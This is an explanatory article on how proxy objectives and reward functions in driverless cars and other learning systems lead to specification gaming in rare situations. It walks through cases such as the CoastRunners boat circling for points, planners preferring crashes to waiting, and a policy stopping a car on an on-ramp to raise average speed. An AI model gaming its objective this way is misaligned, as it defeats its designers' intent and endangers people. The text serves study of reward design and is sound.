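# How proxy objectives lead autonomous systems to dangerous strategies in rare situations

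## What a proxy objective is and how a driverless car chooses what to do

A proxy objective is the measurable score, or set of priorities, that an autonomous system acts on in place of what its designers want. Designers need one because the system must have some basis for choosing its actions, and nobody can write down everything they want from a car or a robot. The action that does best by the proxy is usually one the designers would approve of, but in rare situations it is not, and it can be dangerous.

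In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the software had determined that the car might be blocking the bus, and Waymo had designed it to keep out of the way of buses. No collisions resulted. Keeping clear of buses is a sensible priority on almost any street, but here it led cars to pass buses that had signalled them to wait.

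### The vocabulary, with one car and one van

Suppose a driverless car carrying a passenger on a two-lane street comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane. The *intended goal* is everything the designers want from the trip, including what they never wrote down: take the passenger to the right door, hurt nobody, obey the law, and avoid waiting indefinitely behind a stopped van, but wait if its driver is lowering a wheelchair ramp. The *proxy objective*, which the car is scored on, might award points for distance covered and subtract points for hard braking and predicted collisions, without accounting for the ramp. This mismatch between the proxy and the intended goal is a *misspecification*. When a system scores well by a strategy that defeats the intended goal, researchers call it *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*.

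Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the usual formal version. A *reward function* $R$ gives a number to each step of a drive, based on the state of the world before the step, the action the car took and the state afterwards. The sum over all steps is the score of the whole drive, $\tau$:

$$G(\tau) = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n,$$

where $r_1$ is the reward that $R$ gives to the first step and $r_n$ the reward for the last.

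A *policy*, $\pi$, is the rule, usually learned, that the car uses to pick an action from what it observes. Its value, $J(\pi)$, is the expected score, $E[G(\tau)]$, over the drives that the policy produces. Training searches for a policy that maximizes $J$. Engineers who work on planning often reverse the sign, call the result a *cost function* and minimize it.

$J$ ranks policies, and a different $J$ will generally rank them differently. Knox and colleagues therefore write that even a perfect optimiser is "only as good as the performance metric it is optimizing". For driving, that metric must combine progress, journey time, collisions, legality, fuel, vehicle wear, the passenger's experience and the effects on people outside the car into one number. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure whether such a number fits the interests of the people it affects, and for a formal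 account of how designers normally check one, but found neither.

The *training distribution* is the range of situations a system was trained on and how often each occurred. Parked vans are common in it. An *edge case* is a situation so rare that training and testing contain few or no examples. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one in which a vehicle ahead is on fire and the lane past it is physically clear. A car that scored its options only by free space would take that lane.

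### From sensors to steering

An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. The textbook version works in five steps. First, it perceives the scene, using cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) to produce a list of objects, here a stationary van and an oncoming car. Second, it predicts where each object will be over the next few seconds. Third, it generates candidate paths, such as creeping up behind the van or swinging out around it. Fourth, it scores the paths. Fifth, it starts to follow the best one, then repeats the cycle.

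The *planner* is the part of a driverless car that compares possible paths and chooses one. According to *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025), planners commonly have one component that proposes candidate paths and another that scores them. *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) outlines a version used by Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, that runs many times per second.

For the arithmetic one has to go to research planners, which come with published numbers. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, take one path from a learned planner and one from a hand-written planner. A verifier throws out any path on which it predicts an at-fault collision within two seconds, assuming that everybody else holds a constant velocity. Each surviving path gets a score:

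$$S = S_{\text{coll}} \cdot S_{\text{driv}} \cdot S_{\text{dir}} \cdot G_{\text{prog}} \cdot \frac{7\,S_{\text{ttc}} + 5\,S_{\text{prog}} + 2\,S_{\text{comf}}}{14}$$

Every term lies between 0 and 1. $S_{\text{coll}}$, $S_{\text{driv}}$ and $S_{\text{dir}}$ cover collisions, staying on the drivable surface and driving against traffic. These terms are multiplied, so a zero in any of them gives the path a score of zero. The fraction is a weighted average of time to collision, progress and comfort, with weights of 7, 5 and 2. $G_{\text{prog}}$ penalises standing still. It equals 1 if the path covers at least a fifth of the distance expected at the car's current speed, and decreases proportionally below that.

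When the car meets the van, it can creep up behind it or swing out. The weights used here are the published ones, but the sub-scores are invented for illustration. Creeping is smooth and safe, so comfort and time to collision both score 1. But the car covers only a tenth of the expected distance, which gives 0.1 for progress, 0.5 for the gate and about 0.34 in total. A path that covers no ground scores zero, however safe it is. Swinging out scores 0.9 for progress and 0.8 each for comfort and time to collision. The total is about 0.84, or 0.42 if the stretch against traffic is long enough to halve the score. Either total is higher than the score for creeping, so the car swings out.

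The designers probably want this for a parked van. If the van were a school bus with its red lights on, the numbers would be the same, because no term in the formula refers to lights or to children. Le Large and colleagues built Mosaic for benchmark simulations and kept its verifier simple on purpose, so the example can't be used to judge cars in service. It does show that the planner never weighs a consideration that its formula leaves out.

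If neither path passes the verifier, Mosaic brakes hard in a straight line. Driverless cars on public roads have a related last resort called the *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state that the car should reach when it cannot safely continue.

Some companies combine the five steps in an end-to-end system, where a single learned model turns sensor data into a driving plan. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a vice president at Waymo, which sells a competing design, says competitors increasingly rely on such systems and calls this risky. In Waymo's design, one large model handles perception, prediction and path generation, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

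### Where the objective enters

Mosaic's formula is a hand-written cost function. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists distance, comfort, safety, energy use and collision risk as the usual terms in such a function. Anyone can read the formula and argue with it. Its weakness is that some aspects of driving are hard to write as rules. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the examples of whether a lane change looks natural and whether the car yields at the right moment.

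Developers can learn the reward from people instead. Aurora fits a function that gives each possible path a reward, and adjusts it until the paths that expert human drivers took are the most probable. Motional, another developer, combines this with a search. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the search finds promising safe candidates and a learned score then picks the most human-like one. The proxy is then resemblance to good drivers, which is a better stand-in than most formulas on an ordinary street but a poor one in situations where there is no record of good drivers. Bagnell concedes this for cases like wrong-way traffic on a motorway, where expert demonstrations may be missing or wrong. Aurora covers those cases with hand-written "invariants", such as never leaving the roadway.

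Imitation learning goes further and does without a separate score for driving. The system learns to reproduce what an expert did, as *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) sums it up, and the proxy is the closeness of the copy. A copy can be close for bad reasons. Earlier studies that Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, brings together found learned planners that simply repeated the expert's previous action. (A system may also learn a goal that matched the intended one only during training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.)

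Objectives can also be priorities with no numbers attached. In Mosaic's top priority, any path that passes the verifier ranks above the emergency stop. Waymo's instruction to avoid impeding buses is also a priority. Problems arise when two priorities apply at once.

Companies seldom publish enough detail to check which of these they use. Waymo writes that its software receives "rewards or penalties" in simulation but gives no formula. Aurora explains its method but not its weights. Outsiders therefore have to infer a commercial car's objective from its behaviour and from what the company tells regulators.

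### Misreading the scene, or preferring the wrong action

When a driverless car hits a van, the cause may be a failure of perception, prediction or planning. In a perception failure, the software never detected the van. In a prediction failure, it detected the van but wrongly forecast that the van would pull away. In a planning failure, it located the van and forecast its movement correctly but still ranked the dangerous path highest. Researchers who diagnose simulated accidents, as in *ROCAS* (2024), use the same three categories.

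We can tell a perception error from a flawed objective by asking whether the system would still have chosen the action if it had read the scene correctly. If so, better sensors won't help, and the objective is suspect. Otherwise, the objective may be fine.

This test can be run in a simulator. *MoDitector* (2025) reports an experiment that replaced one module's output with the truth and replayed the scenario. Using true object positions removed 89.2% of the safety violations attributed to perception, and using true trajectories removed 89.3% of those attributed to prediction. Planning has no single correct output, so the experimenters substituted immediate braking, and every violation disappeared. This shows that braking would have avoided these violations, but not whether the planner had the wrong objective or searched badly.

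Look reversed the experiment, keeping the reading of the scene fixed and swapping the planner. It tested UniAD, an end-to-end research model, in 436 simulated scenarios. UniAD's learned planner hit a car in 182 of them. In 31 of those 182, a textbook planner using the same detections and forecasts completed the route, so perception can't explain those collisions. In one, a car stood still 20 metres ahead; UniAD's planner drove into it after four seconds, while the textbook planner steered around it. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and nobody can tell from this experiment which part of the system was at fault. In the remaining 20, the textbook planner neither hit a car nor finished the route. UniAD's planner was therefore at fault in at least 31 collisions, though only one model was tested. The textbook planner did no better against cars that steered straight at it, because it relied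 on UniAD's forecasts, which did not predict the turn.

A car's planning can fail even when its objective is sound, because the planner may never have generated a safe path to score. Before blaming the objective, one should also check, where the records allow, whether the planner generated a safe path but scored another one better.

In learned systems, it is harder to tell whether a failure comes from the prediction or the objective. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes attempts to correct a model's internal forecast of other cars and observe how its own plan changed. In the failures, the plan stayed the same or changed in the wrong direction after the forecast was corrected, and there was no explicit score to inspect. The school-bus case is also hard to classify, because a change to the prediction software triggered it, but the fix changed which priority takes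 precedence.

### From Goodhart's law to the boat race

The underlying idea is older than driverless cars. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually paraphrased as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A measure is useful because it normally changes along with the thing people care about. Someone who targets the measure itself may find ways to change it without changing that thing.

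Computers turned out to be good at finding those ways. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and selected them for the horizontal speed of their centre of mass. He hoped for walkers but got tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over.

The best-known example is an agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The intended goal was to finish the race. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and Clark and Amodei assumed that the points would reflect that goal. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) analyses the points as a *shaping reward*, an extra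 reward given on the way to a goal to make learning easier, which in this case changed which behaviour was optimal.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) judge in *AI Finds A Way* that such behaviour is still common ten years later. They collected 26 anecdotes about systems ranging from older game-playing agents to recent language models, 16 of them newly documented and told by the researchers involved. The anecdotes show that the problem occurs under very different methods, but not how often, because nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened. They remark that the boat agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out a little differently or if there had been no lagoon. The same reward function could have seemed like a good one on another track.

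Dharna and colleagues divide the cases into two kinds. In the first, the score is flawed, as in the boat race. In the second, the score is reasonable, but the environment lets the system score well in an unintended way. Their oldest example of the second kind is from 2002, when an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to build an oscillator instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. They call the boundary between the two kinds fuzzy because the score and the environment define the task together.

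Some scores used in driving research are also flawed. The simulator in Look's experiment does not score the direction of travel, so a planner loses no points for using the oncoming lane. On nuPlan, a benchmark that does penalise this, Look found that planners which search for their own path lost points by cutting corners through oncoming traffic. The best of the sixteen textbook planners in the first simulator scored 81.6 on nuPlan's standard test, compared with 90.0 for the leader, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

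## How a scoring formula puts the wrong price on rare outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more of them. Most of the rewards that researchers write for driving are sums. The Mosaic planner multiplies its safety terms, so a predicted collision wipes out the whole score, but in a sum a gain in one term can make up for a loss in another. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, write the weighted version as

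$$r = w_{\text{safety}}\,r_{\text{safety}} + w_{\text{progress}}\,r_{\text{progress}} + w_{\text{comfort}}\,r_{\text{comfort}} + w_{\text{rules}}\,r_{\text{rules}}$$

Each $r$ on the right scores one aspect of driving over one time step, often a tenth of a second. In the simplest designs, the safety term is zero until there is a collision, and then a fixed negative number. The progress term may be metres covered or speed. The comfort term subtracts points for hard acceleration or jerky steering, and the rules term covers things like keeping to the lane. Each $w$ is a weight, which the designer usually picks by hand. Most of the papers in the review leave out the weights and add the terms.

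The weights in a scoring formula determine how much progress offsets a collision. If a metre of progress earns 1 point and a collision loses 200, then 200 metres of progress offset one collision. On an ordinary drive, nobody notices a badly wrong collision weight, because the collision term is zero at almost every step and the weight barely changes the score. The weight matters in the rare situation where the car can make progress only by accepting a real chance of a crash.

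### The crash risk at which driving still pays

Suppose a completed trip scores 100, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −200. If the probability of a crash is $p$, setting off has an expected score of $100(1-p) - 200p$. The car gains nothing either way when this equals the score for staying parked:

$$100(1-p) - 200p = 0, \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

So the car sets off at any crash risk below one in three. Knox and colleagues call this break-even value the *indifference point*. In general, if success scores $S$, a crash scores $-C$ and staying parked scores 0, the indifference point is $S/(S+C)$. Turned round, this gives the penalty for any risk $p$ that the designers are willing to tolerate:

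$$C = S\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For one crash in 10,000 trips, $C$ has to be 999,900, about 5,000 times the penalty in the example. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, which at least gives the weights a common unit. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $20 to the passenger (an invented figure), the penalty for a fatal crash should equal the value of 580,000 trips, or 58 million points on the scale above.

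Many rewards also subtract points for time, which gives staying put a negative score and raises the crash risk the car will accept. In 2018 Isele and colleagues published a reward for crossing a simulated intersection that gives 1 point for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful crossing scores 0.8, a crash halfway −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit −1. With these scores, crossing beats waiting on average as long as fewer than about one attempt in six ends in a crash. If waiting scored 0, the threshold would be about one in fourteen.

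A time penalty can make a guaranteed collision the highest-scoring option. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's 2019 reward for a simulated roundabout subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, so ten seconds of waiting loses as many points as a crash. A collision also ends the drive, which stops the time penalties. If a car using this reward is stuck behind a van that will not move, with no way around it and thirty seconds left, waiting loses 30 points and hitting the van loses about 10. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same failure in general terms and attribute it to the way designers add the objectives together.

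### Why designers keep the penalty small

Raising the crash penalty to a million, the obvious remedy, can stop a policy from learning to drive. A policy starts its training unable to drive. If it crashes on nine of its first ten trips, setting off has an expected score of about −900,000, while standing still scores 0. Training therefore shifts the policy towards standing still, which is the right choice while it drives this badly but keeps it from gathering the experience that would make its driving safe.

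*DriveMind* (2025) describes a baseline whose only reward was a penalty for collisions, so its best strategy was often to stay still. Another baseline, with a richer reward, drove comfortably but often too cautiously because large safety penalties outweighed the rest of its reward. Much smaller safety weights can also hurt performance. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), a simulated car has to recover from a skid and avoid an obstacle. Raising the safety weight from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered its success rate, and so did halving the weight on progress.

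Designers often penalize a car for standing still. *SceneFactory* (2026) subtracts 0.05 points at every step from a car moving at less than a metre per second, to discourage the policy from learning to stop and wait. The penalty helps an untrained policy start moving, but it also applies when the car should stop and wait, such as behind a school bus with its red lights on.

Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy crash penalty can stop a policy from learning, but they argue that this doesn't justify a light one. Training could instead start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or the crash weight could start small and rise to its true value as the policy improves. The weight has to rise because a penalty just large enough to restrain a poor policy without stopping it from driving altogether is far too small for a good policy.

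### Nineteen papers and eight checks

Knox and colleagues evaluated published reward functions by gathering every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving in the top robotics and machine-learning venues. They found 13 and added six from respected venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 to study closely, wrote to the researchers for missing details, and applied eight checks to the reward functions.

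| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving as well as for outcomes, with no guarantee that this is harmless? | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping; none of the 8 studied closely gave a guarantee |
| 2. Order of preference | Does a crash halfway score lower than staying parked? | 7 of 9 scored the crash higher |
| 3. Risk tolerance | How often can a car crash before driving stops paying? | 9 of 9 tolerated more crashes than drunk teenagers have |
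| 4. Loopholes | Does some bad behaviour that the policy learned raise its score? | No catastrophic case, one subtle one |
| 5. Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out an outcome that matters? | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Do two terms count the same outcome twice? | No count given |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the policy behaved? | 8 of 8 who described their process |
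| 8. Incomplete description | Does the paper omit part of the problem's definition? | 9 of 10 |

A reward that fails any of the first five checks is faulty, while failing any of the last three is a warning. The second and third checks apply to only nine of the ten closely studied papers, because the simulated car in the tenth could not crash.

One of the seven rewards that failed the second check came with CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, in 2017. In full, it is

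$$r = d + \frac{v}{20} - \frac{c}{50{,}000} - 2\,(s + o)$$

Here $d$ is the progress along the route in one time step, in metres, $v$ is the change in speed, in km/h, and $c$ is the change in collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1. The terms $s$ and $o$ are the changes in the share of the car that is on the pavement and in the opposite lane, respectively. Knox and colleagues estimate that completing a one-kilometre route scores 1,003. A drive that ends halfway in a total wreck, with the car fully in the opposite lane, scores 501. Staying parked scores 0.

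Wrecking the car lowers the score by only as much as a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress adds. Under the same assumptions, a drive that ends in a total wreck scores higher than staying parked, no matter how early the crash comes. The weight on damage would have to be about 25 million times larger just to make a wreck halfway through the drive score as low as staying parked.

The CARLA reward still ranks a completed trip well above a crash, so training discourages crashes on routes that the policy can drive safely. The policy avoids crashing there because a collision ends the drive and forfeits the remaining progress. That deterrent fails when no safe way forward exists and the right decision is to stop.

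Only two of the nine rewards scored a crash below staying parked, and both still gave driving a higher score than staying parked even at very high crash rates. Under Isele and colleagues' reward, driving and staying parked score equally at one collision every 0.11 km. The stricter reward, from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive, has a collision penalty that grows with the square of the speed, but the two options still score equally at one collision every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimated how often Americans aged 16 and 17 have police-reported collisions, then multiplied the rate by 37 for drivers over the alcohol limit. Under the LeTS-Drive reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers would still score higher by driving than by staying parked.

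These estimates depend on assumptions about route length and speed, but differences this large would remain under quite different assumptions. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. All nine were for research, mostly in simulators, so we can't infer from them what risks a commercial car would take.

### Missing terms and payments for the wrong steps

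Raising a weight only helps if the formula includes a term for the outcome in question. Of the eight attributes that Knox and colleagues looked for, the published reward functions most often covered just journey time, collisions and progress. They say this judgement is subjective because there is no agreed list of attributes. Abouelazm and colleagues similarly found that papers often leave out comfort.

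A scoring formula can also include a penalty for collisions but make it too coarse. Many of the rewards in their review give the same penalty for a low-speed bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some designers vary the penalty by speed or by what the car hit. Others use collision damage, which a simulator can calculate but a real car hardly can. A flat penalty also ignores how much distance the car keeps, so a near miss scores as well as passing at a safe distance.

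*Reward shaping* causes a different problem. The true reward for a drive arrives mostly at the end, and a learning algorithm struggles to identify which of several thousand steps led to it. So designers reward steps that usually go with good driving. The reward functions in Knox and colleagues' survey give points for keeping to the middle of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or not changing lanes. Each of these is wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

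CIRL, a 2018 system, subtracts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian. It also subtracts 100 points for every time step, or tenth of a second, that the car overlaps the oncoming lane. A car that spends one second in that lane to avoid a pedestrian therefore loses 1,000 points, ten times the penalty for the collision. A collision also ends the drive, so the car would lose its speed reward for the rest of the route. That loss is usually large enough to make swerving score higher, but not in the last second or so before the destination, when little speed reward is left.

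Shaping can be safe, and the usual guarantee is *policy invariance*, meaning that the best policies are the same with the extra rewards as without them. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed one way to get it. The designer assigns each position a number for how promising it is, and the system earns the change in that number at each step. In the simplest version, a car that drives in a circle ends where it began and earns nothing, so the circling in the CoastRunners boat race would have earned nothing either. The designer has to keep the shaping separate from the true reward, which was not done for any of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely.

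### Tuning until it works

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues followed roughly the same steps. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy on it, looked at what the policy did, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues suspect this process is why they found no catastrophic loopholes. But it only corrects faults that designers see in the situations they train on, so the formula can still be wrong in others.

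Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this on people in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 percent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for a small game. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

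When food and water were in neighbouring corners, the best policy under 83 percent of the rewards was also the best at the real goal. When they were in opposite corners, this was true of only 47 percent. One participant's reward gave half a point per step for being hungry but not thirsty. This flaw did no harm when the food was close to the water, but when it was far away, the best policy under this reward left the agent hungry, because the long walk to the food put the half-points at risk.

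Participants' comments suggest where such errors come from. Most (83 percent) ranked the four states by how good each one seemed and assigned numbers to match. Only 30 percent mentioned how the numbers would add up over time. One participant judged that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry, and wrote a reward function whose best policy was to drink water forever.

People also tuned their rewards to the learning algorithm they were using. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout. Of these, 15 had earlier discarded a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents did after training on them, then changed only how heavily the algorithm discounted future reward and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated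 (0.07, where 1 would mean the same order).

The study used one toy problem, and most of the participants were students. A driving team has more time and more people, but it also has far more than four numbers to choose and can't compute the best policy to check its answer, so there is little reason to think its task is easier. Booth and colleagues take the results as support for the approach of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a definition of it.

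### Checking a reward before anyone trains on it

The 2024 review found no comprehensive framework for validating reward functions apart from Knox and colleagues' eight manual checks, some of which Abouelazm and colleagues think are impractical to do by hand. To rule out loopholes, for example, someone would have to foresee every odd behaviour that the reward might encourage in traffic. They call for an automatic framework and suggest building it on software that already generates critical scenarios to test driving policies.

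They also criticise the weighted sum itself. There are no intuitive guidelines for choosing the weights, and the best weights for a motorway merge may be wrong for a city street. None of the rewards they reviewed adjusted to the driving context. One alternative ranks the objectives in strict order, so that comfort counts only once safety has reached a threshold. This removes the need for weights, but someone still has to choose the thresholds, and no two objectives can be equally important.

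*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) provides part of an automatic check. It represents the reward as a small state machine alongside a model of the vehicle. When the car gets too close to an obstacle, the safety reward starts to fall and the rewards for comfort and progress stop growing. A program then searches for cases where the weighted total is still positive in the unsafe state. If it finds one, the designers get the counterexample before training starts. The guarantee covers only the dangers that the model includes.

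*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses a language model to write many candidate rewards for a racing game. It filters them with a rank correlation that measures alignment, then trains agents only on the candidates that score best. This resembles Knox and colleagues' second check, except that software does the comparison.

### Rewards in 2025 and 2026

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the weighted sum is still the norm and warns that too many terms make tuning harder and send conflicting signals. SceneFactory's reward, for example, has ten terms, and its designers report that the weights took "extensive iteration". *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up progress, speed, lane position and a final reward or penalty. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with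 Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) averages speed, lane position and steering, and gives a flat −10 for any accident, including dangerous stops as well as collisions.

*CORAL* (2026) changes the weights on its step-by-step terms as training advances. This resembles Knox and colleagues' proposal to raise the crash weight gradually, but *CORAL*'s schedule doesn't include collisions. The bonus for reaching the goal grows from stage to stage, so unless the crash penalty grows too, it shrinks relative to that bonus.

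One change is a move towards very simple rewards. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) began with a popular shaped reward from the Roach system and found that it sometimes taught cars to wait at green lights. The reward gave points for driving at the desired speed, which is zero at a red light, so a stationary car collected points for as long as the light stayed red. Because lights in the simulator are red most of the time, a car could easily collect points by sitting through the short green phase and waiting for the next red.

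Their replacement pays for one thing, the percentage of the route completed:

$$r_t = RC_t \cdot \prod p_t - T$$

$RC_t$ is the share of the route covered in the step, and each $p_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the drive. $T$ is a final penalty of 1 for a collision or a red-light violation, and 0 otherwise. A whole route is worth at most 100 points, so the system gains no extra points by loitering.

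With the standard training set-up, the simple reward scored lower than Roach's on a CARLA benchmark, 21 against 34. When each training update used four times as much data, the simple reward rose to 38 and Roach's fell to 2, because its policy got stuck not driving on many routes. With further scaling, the simple reward reached 64, and its policy collided with other vehicles at about a seventh of the rate of Roach's. A hand-written planner that had inside information about the test scenarios scored 73.

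The simpler reward removed a loophole and most of the shaping, and the cars drove better, but its crash penalty is still too small. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, while one that stays parked scores 0, so the formula favors setting off at any level of risk. Seven of the nine older rewards had the same fault. Jaeger and colleagues chose the small penalty deliberately, so that training would not punish the car for starting to drive. The benchmark can't reveal the problem, because a car that stays parked scores zero there too.

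Other simple rewards set similar trade-offs between arriving and crashing. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision. If a crash ended the car's chances of arriving, driving would have a higher expected score than staying put until the chance of a crash reached 57 percent. But the simulation lets cars continue after a collision, so a car that crashes once and then arrives scores 0.25, more than one that never left. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) use a reward that covers only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. They say it needs almost no tuning, but it leaves out comfort and lane alignment. Their benchmark scores both, but gives zero for an at-fault crash or for not arriving.

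Another option is to vary the collision penalty during training. Sisask and colleagues (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, draw the collision weight at random between 0 and 1. Even at a weight of 1, a collision at 10 metres per second subtracts 2 points, the same as the reward for eight waypoints, although at weights of 0.5 and above it also ends the drive. Distelzweig and colleagues train one of their policies with the weights as an input, so a user can later choose cautious or aggressive driving without retraining. Someone still has to choose the setting, and the policy can only be as cautious as the highest crash penalty in its training range makes it.

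## Why stronger optimisation can make a flawed objective more dangerous

A flawed reward function does harm only if training finds a policy that exploits the flaw, and a weak optimiser often fails to find one. It tries few alternatives, or its network is too small to represent a complicated manoeuvre, so the policy stays close to ordinary driving. Designers choose a proxy with ordinary driving in mind, so the proxy mostly matches the intended goal there. A stronger optimiser searches further and reaches actions and states the designers did not consider, where the proxy may not match the goal at all.

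The same thing can happen in a planner that scores candidate paths. Suppose one path in a thousand is dangerous but outscores every safe path because the scoring formula leaves something out. A planner that generates ten random candidates will include such a path about one time in a hundred. A planner that generates 5,000 will include one more than 99 percent of the time, and will choose it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of language models, similarly explains that strong search pushes policies towards regions where "the proxy extrapolates poorly".

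### Nine wrong proxies in four simulators

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this systematically in four simulators. In the first, a controller sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among many human-driven ones. In the second, a policymaker tightens or loosens social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak. In the third, a controller doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river.

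For each simulator, the researchers wrote a "true" reward and one or more incorrect versions, or proxies, for a total of nine proxies. They trained policies on the proxies and evaluated them on the true rewards. Some proxies had the right terms with the wrong weights. Others replaced one quantity with a seemingly similar one, such as using average speed instead of commuting time. One had the wrong scope because it measured speed only near a merge.

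Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by making the network larger, increasing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As further checks, they trained for longer in Riverraid, let the traffic controller set accelerations more precisely, and gave the COVID policymaker better information through more random testing.

For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a size where the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these shifts *phase transitions* and warn that they are hard to predict from the trend among smaller networks. The true reward did not fall with the other four proxies. One rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also scored more points in the actual game because they survived long enough to pass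 more checkpoints.

The other measures of capability mostly showed the same pattern. In the traffic task, finer control lowered the true reward while the proxy's score stayed about the same. More COVID testing also lowered the true reward slightly. Longer training in Riverraid, with a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little, first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Pan and colleagues list that proxy among the four harmless ones, so a proxy that is harmless with a larger network may still fail under longer training.

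Some of the five failures are less worrying than others, because Pan and colleagues chose the true rewards as well as the proxies. In the diabetes simulator, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost to a patient with little money. The larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital bills. A later study of the same simulator made health the true reward and emphasised cost in the proxy. In the COVID simulator, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It received less true reward because early restrictions are politically damaging. Many people would prefer these two "failures" to the intended policies, though the traffic results are harder to defend.

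### The blocked on-ramp

In one of the traffic simulations, cars on an on-ramp merge onto a busy highway. The simulated human drivers go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car ahead. A controller sets the acceleration of the other cars, and observes the position and speed of those cars and their immediate neighbours. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. On a normal road, faster traffic means shorter commutes.

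Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger ones learned to stop their car on the ramp, leaving its passengers stuck there. This raised the average speed because cars on the highway no longer had to slow down for the merging car, and they greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp.

An example with invented numbers shows why this scores well. Ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with a kilometre to go. If the car on the ramp merges, all eleven travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds each, or 550 seconds in total. If it stops, the other ten travel at 25 metres per second, which raises the average speed from 20 to 22.7. Those ten cars take 400 seconds in total, but the stopped car adds another second for every second it waits. After 150 seconds, the total commuting time is worse than if it had merged, and it keeps growing.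 The average speed stays at 22.7 because the stopped car counts as a single zero however long it waits.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reproduced the case, using total commuting time as the true reward. A policy modelled on human driving scored −2,280. The policy trained on average speed scored −57,380, about 25 times worse. A policy trained on the true reward scored −930.

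### Trying to detect the bad policies

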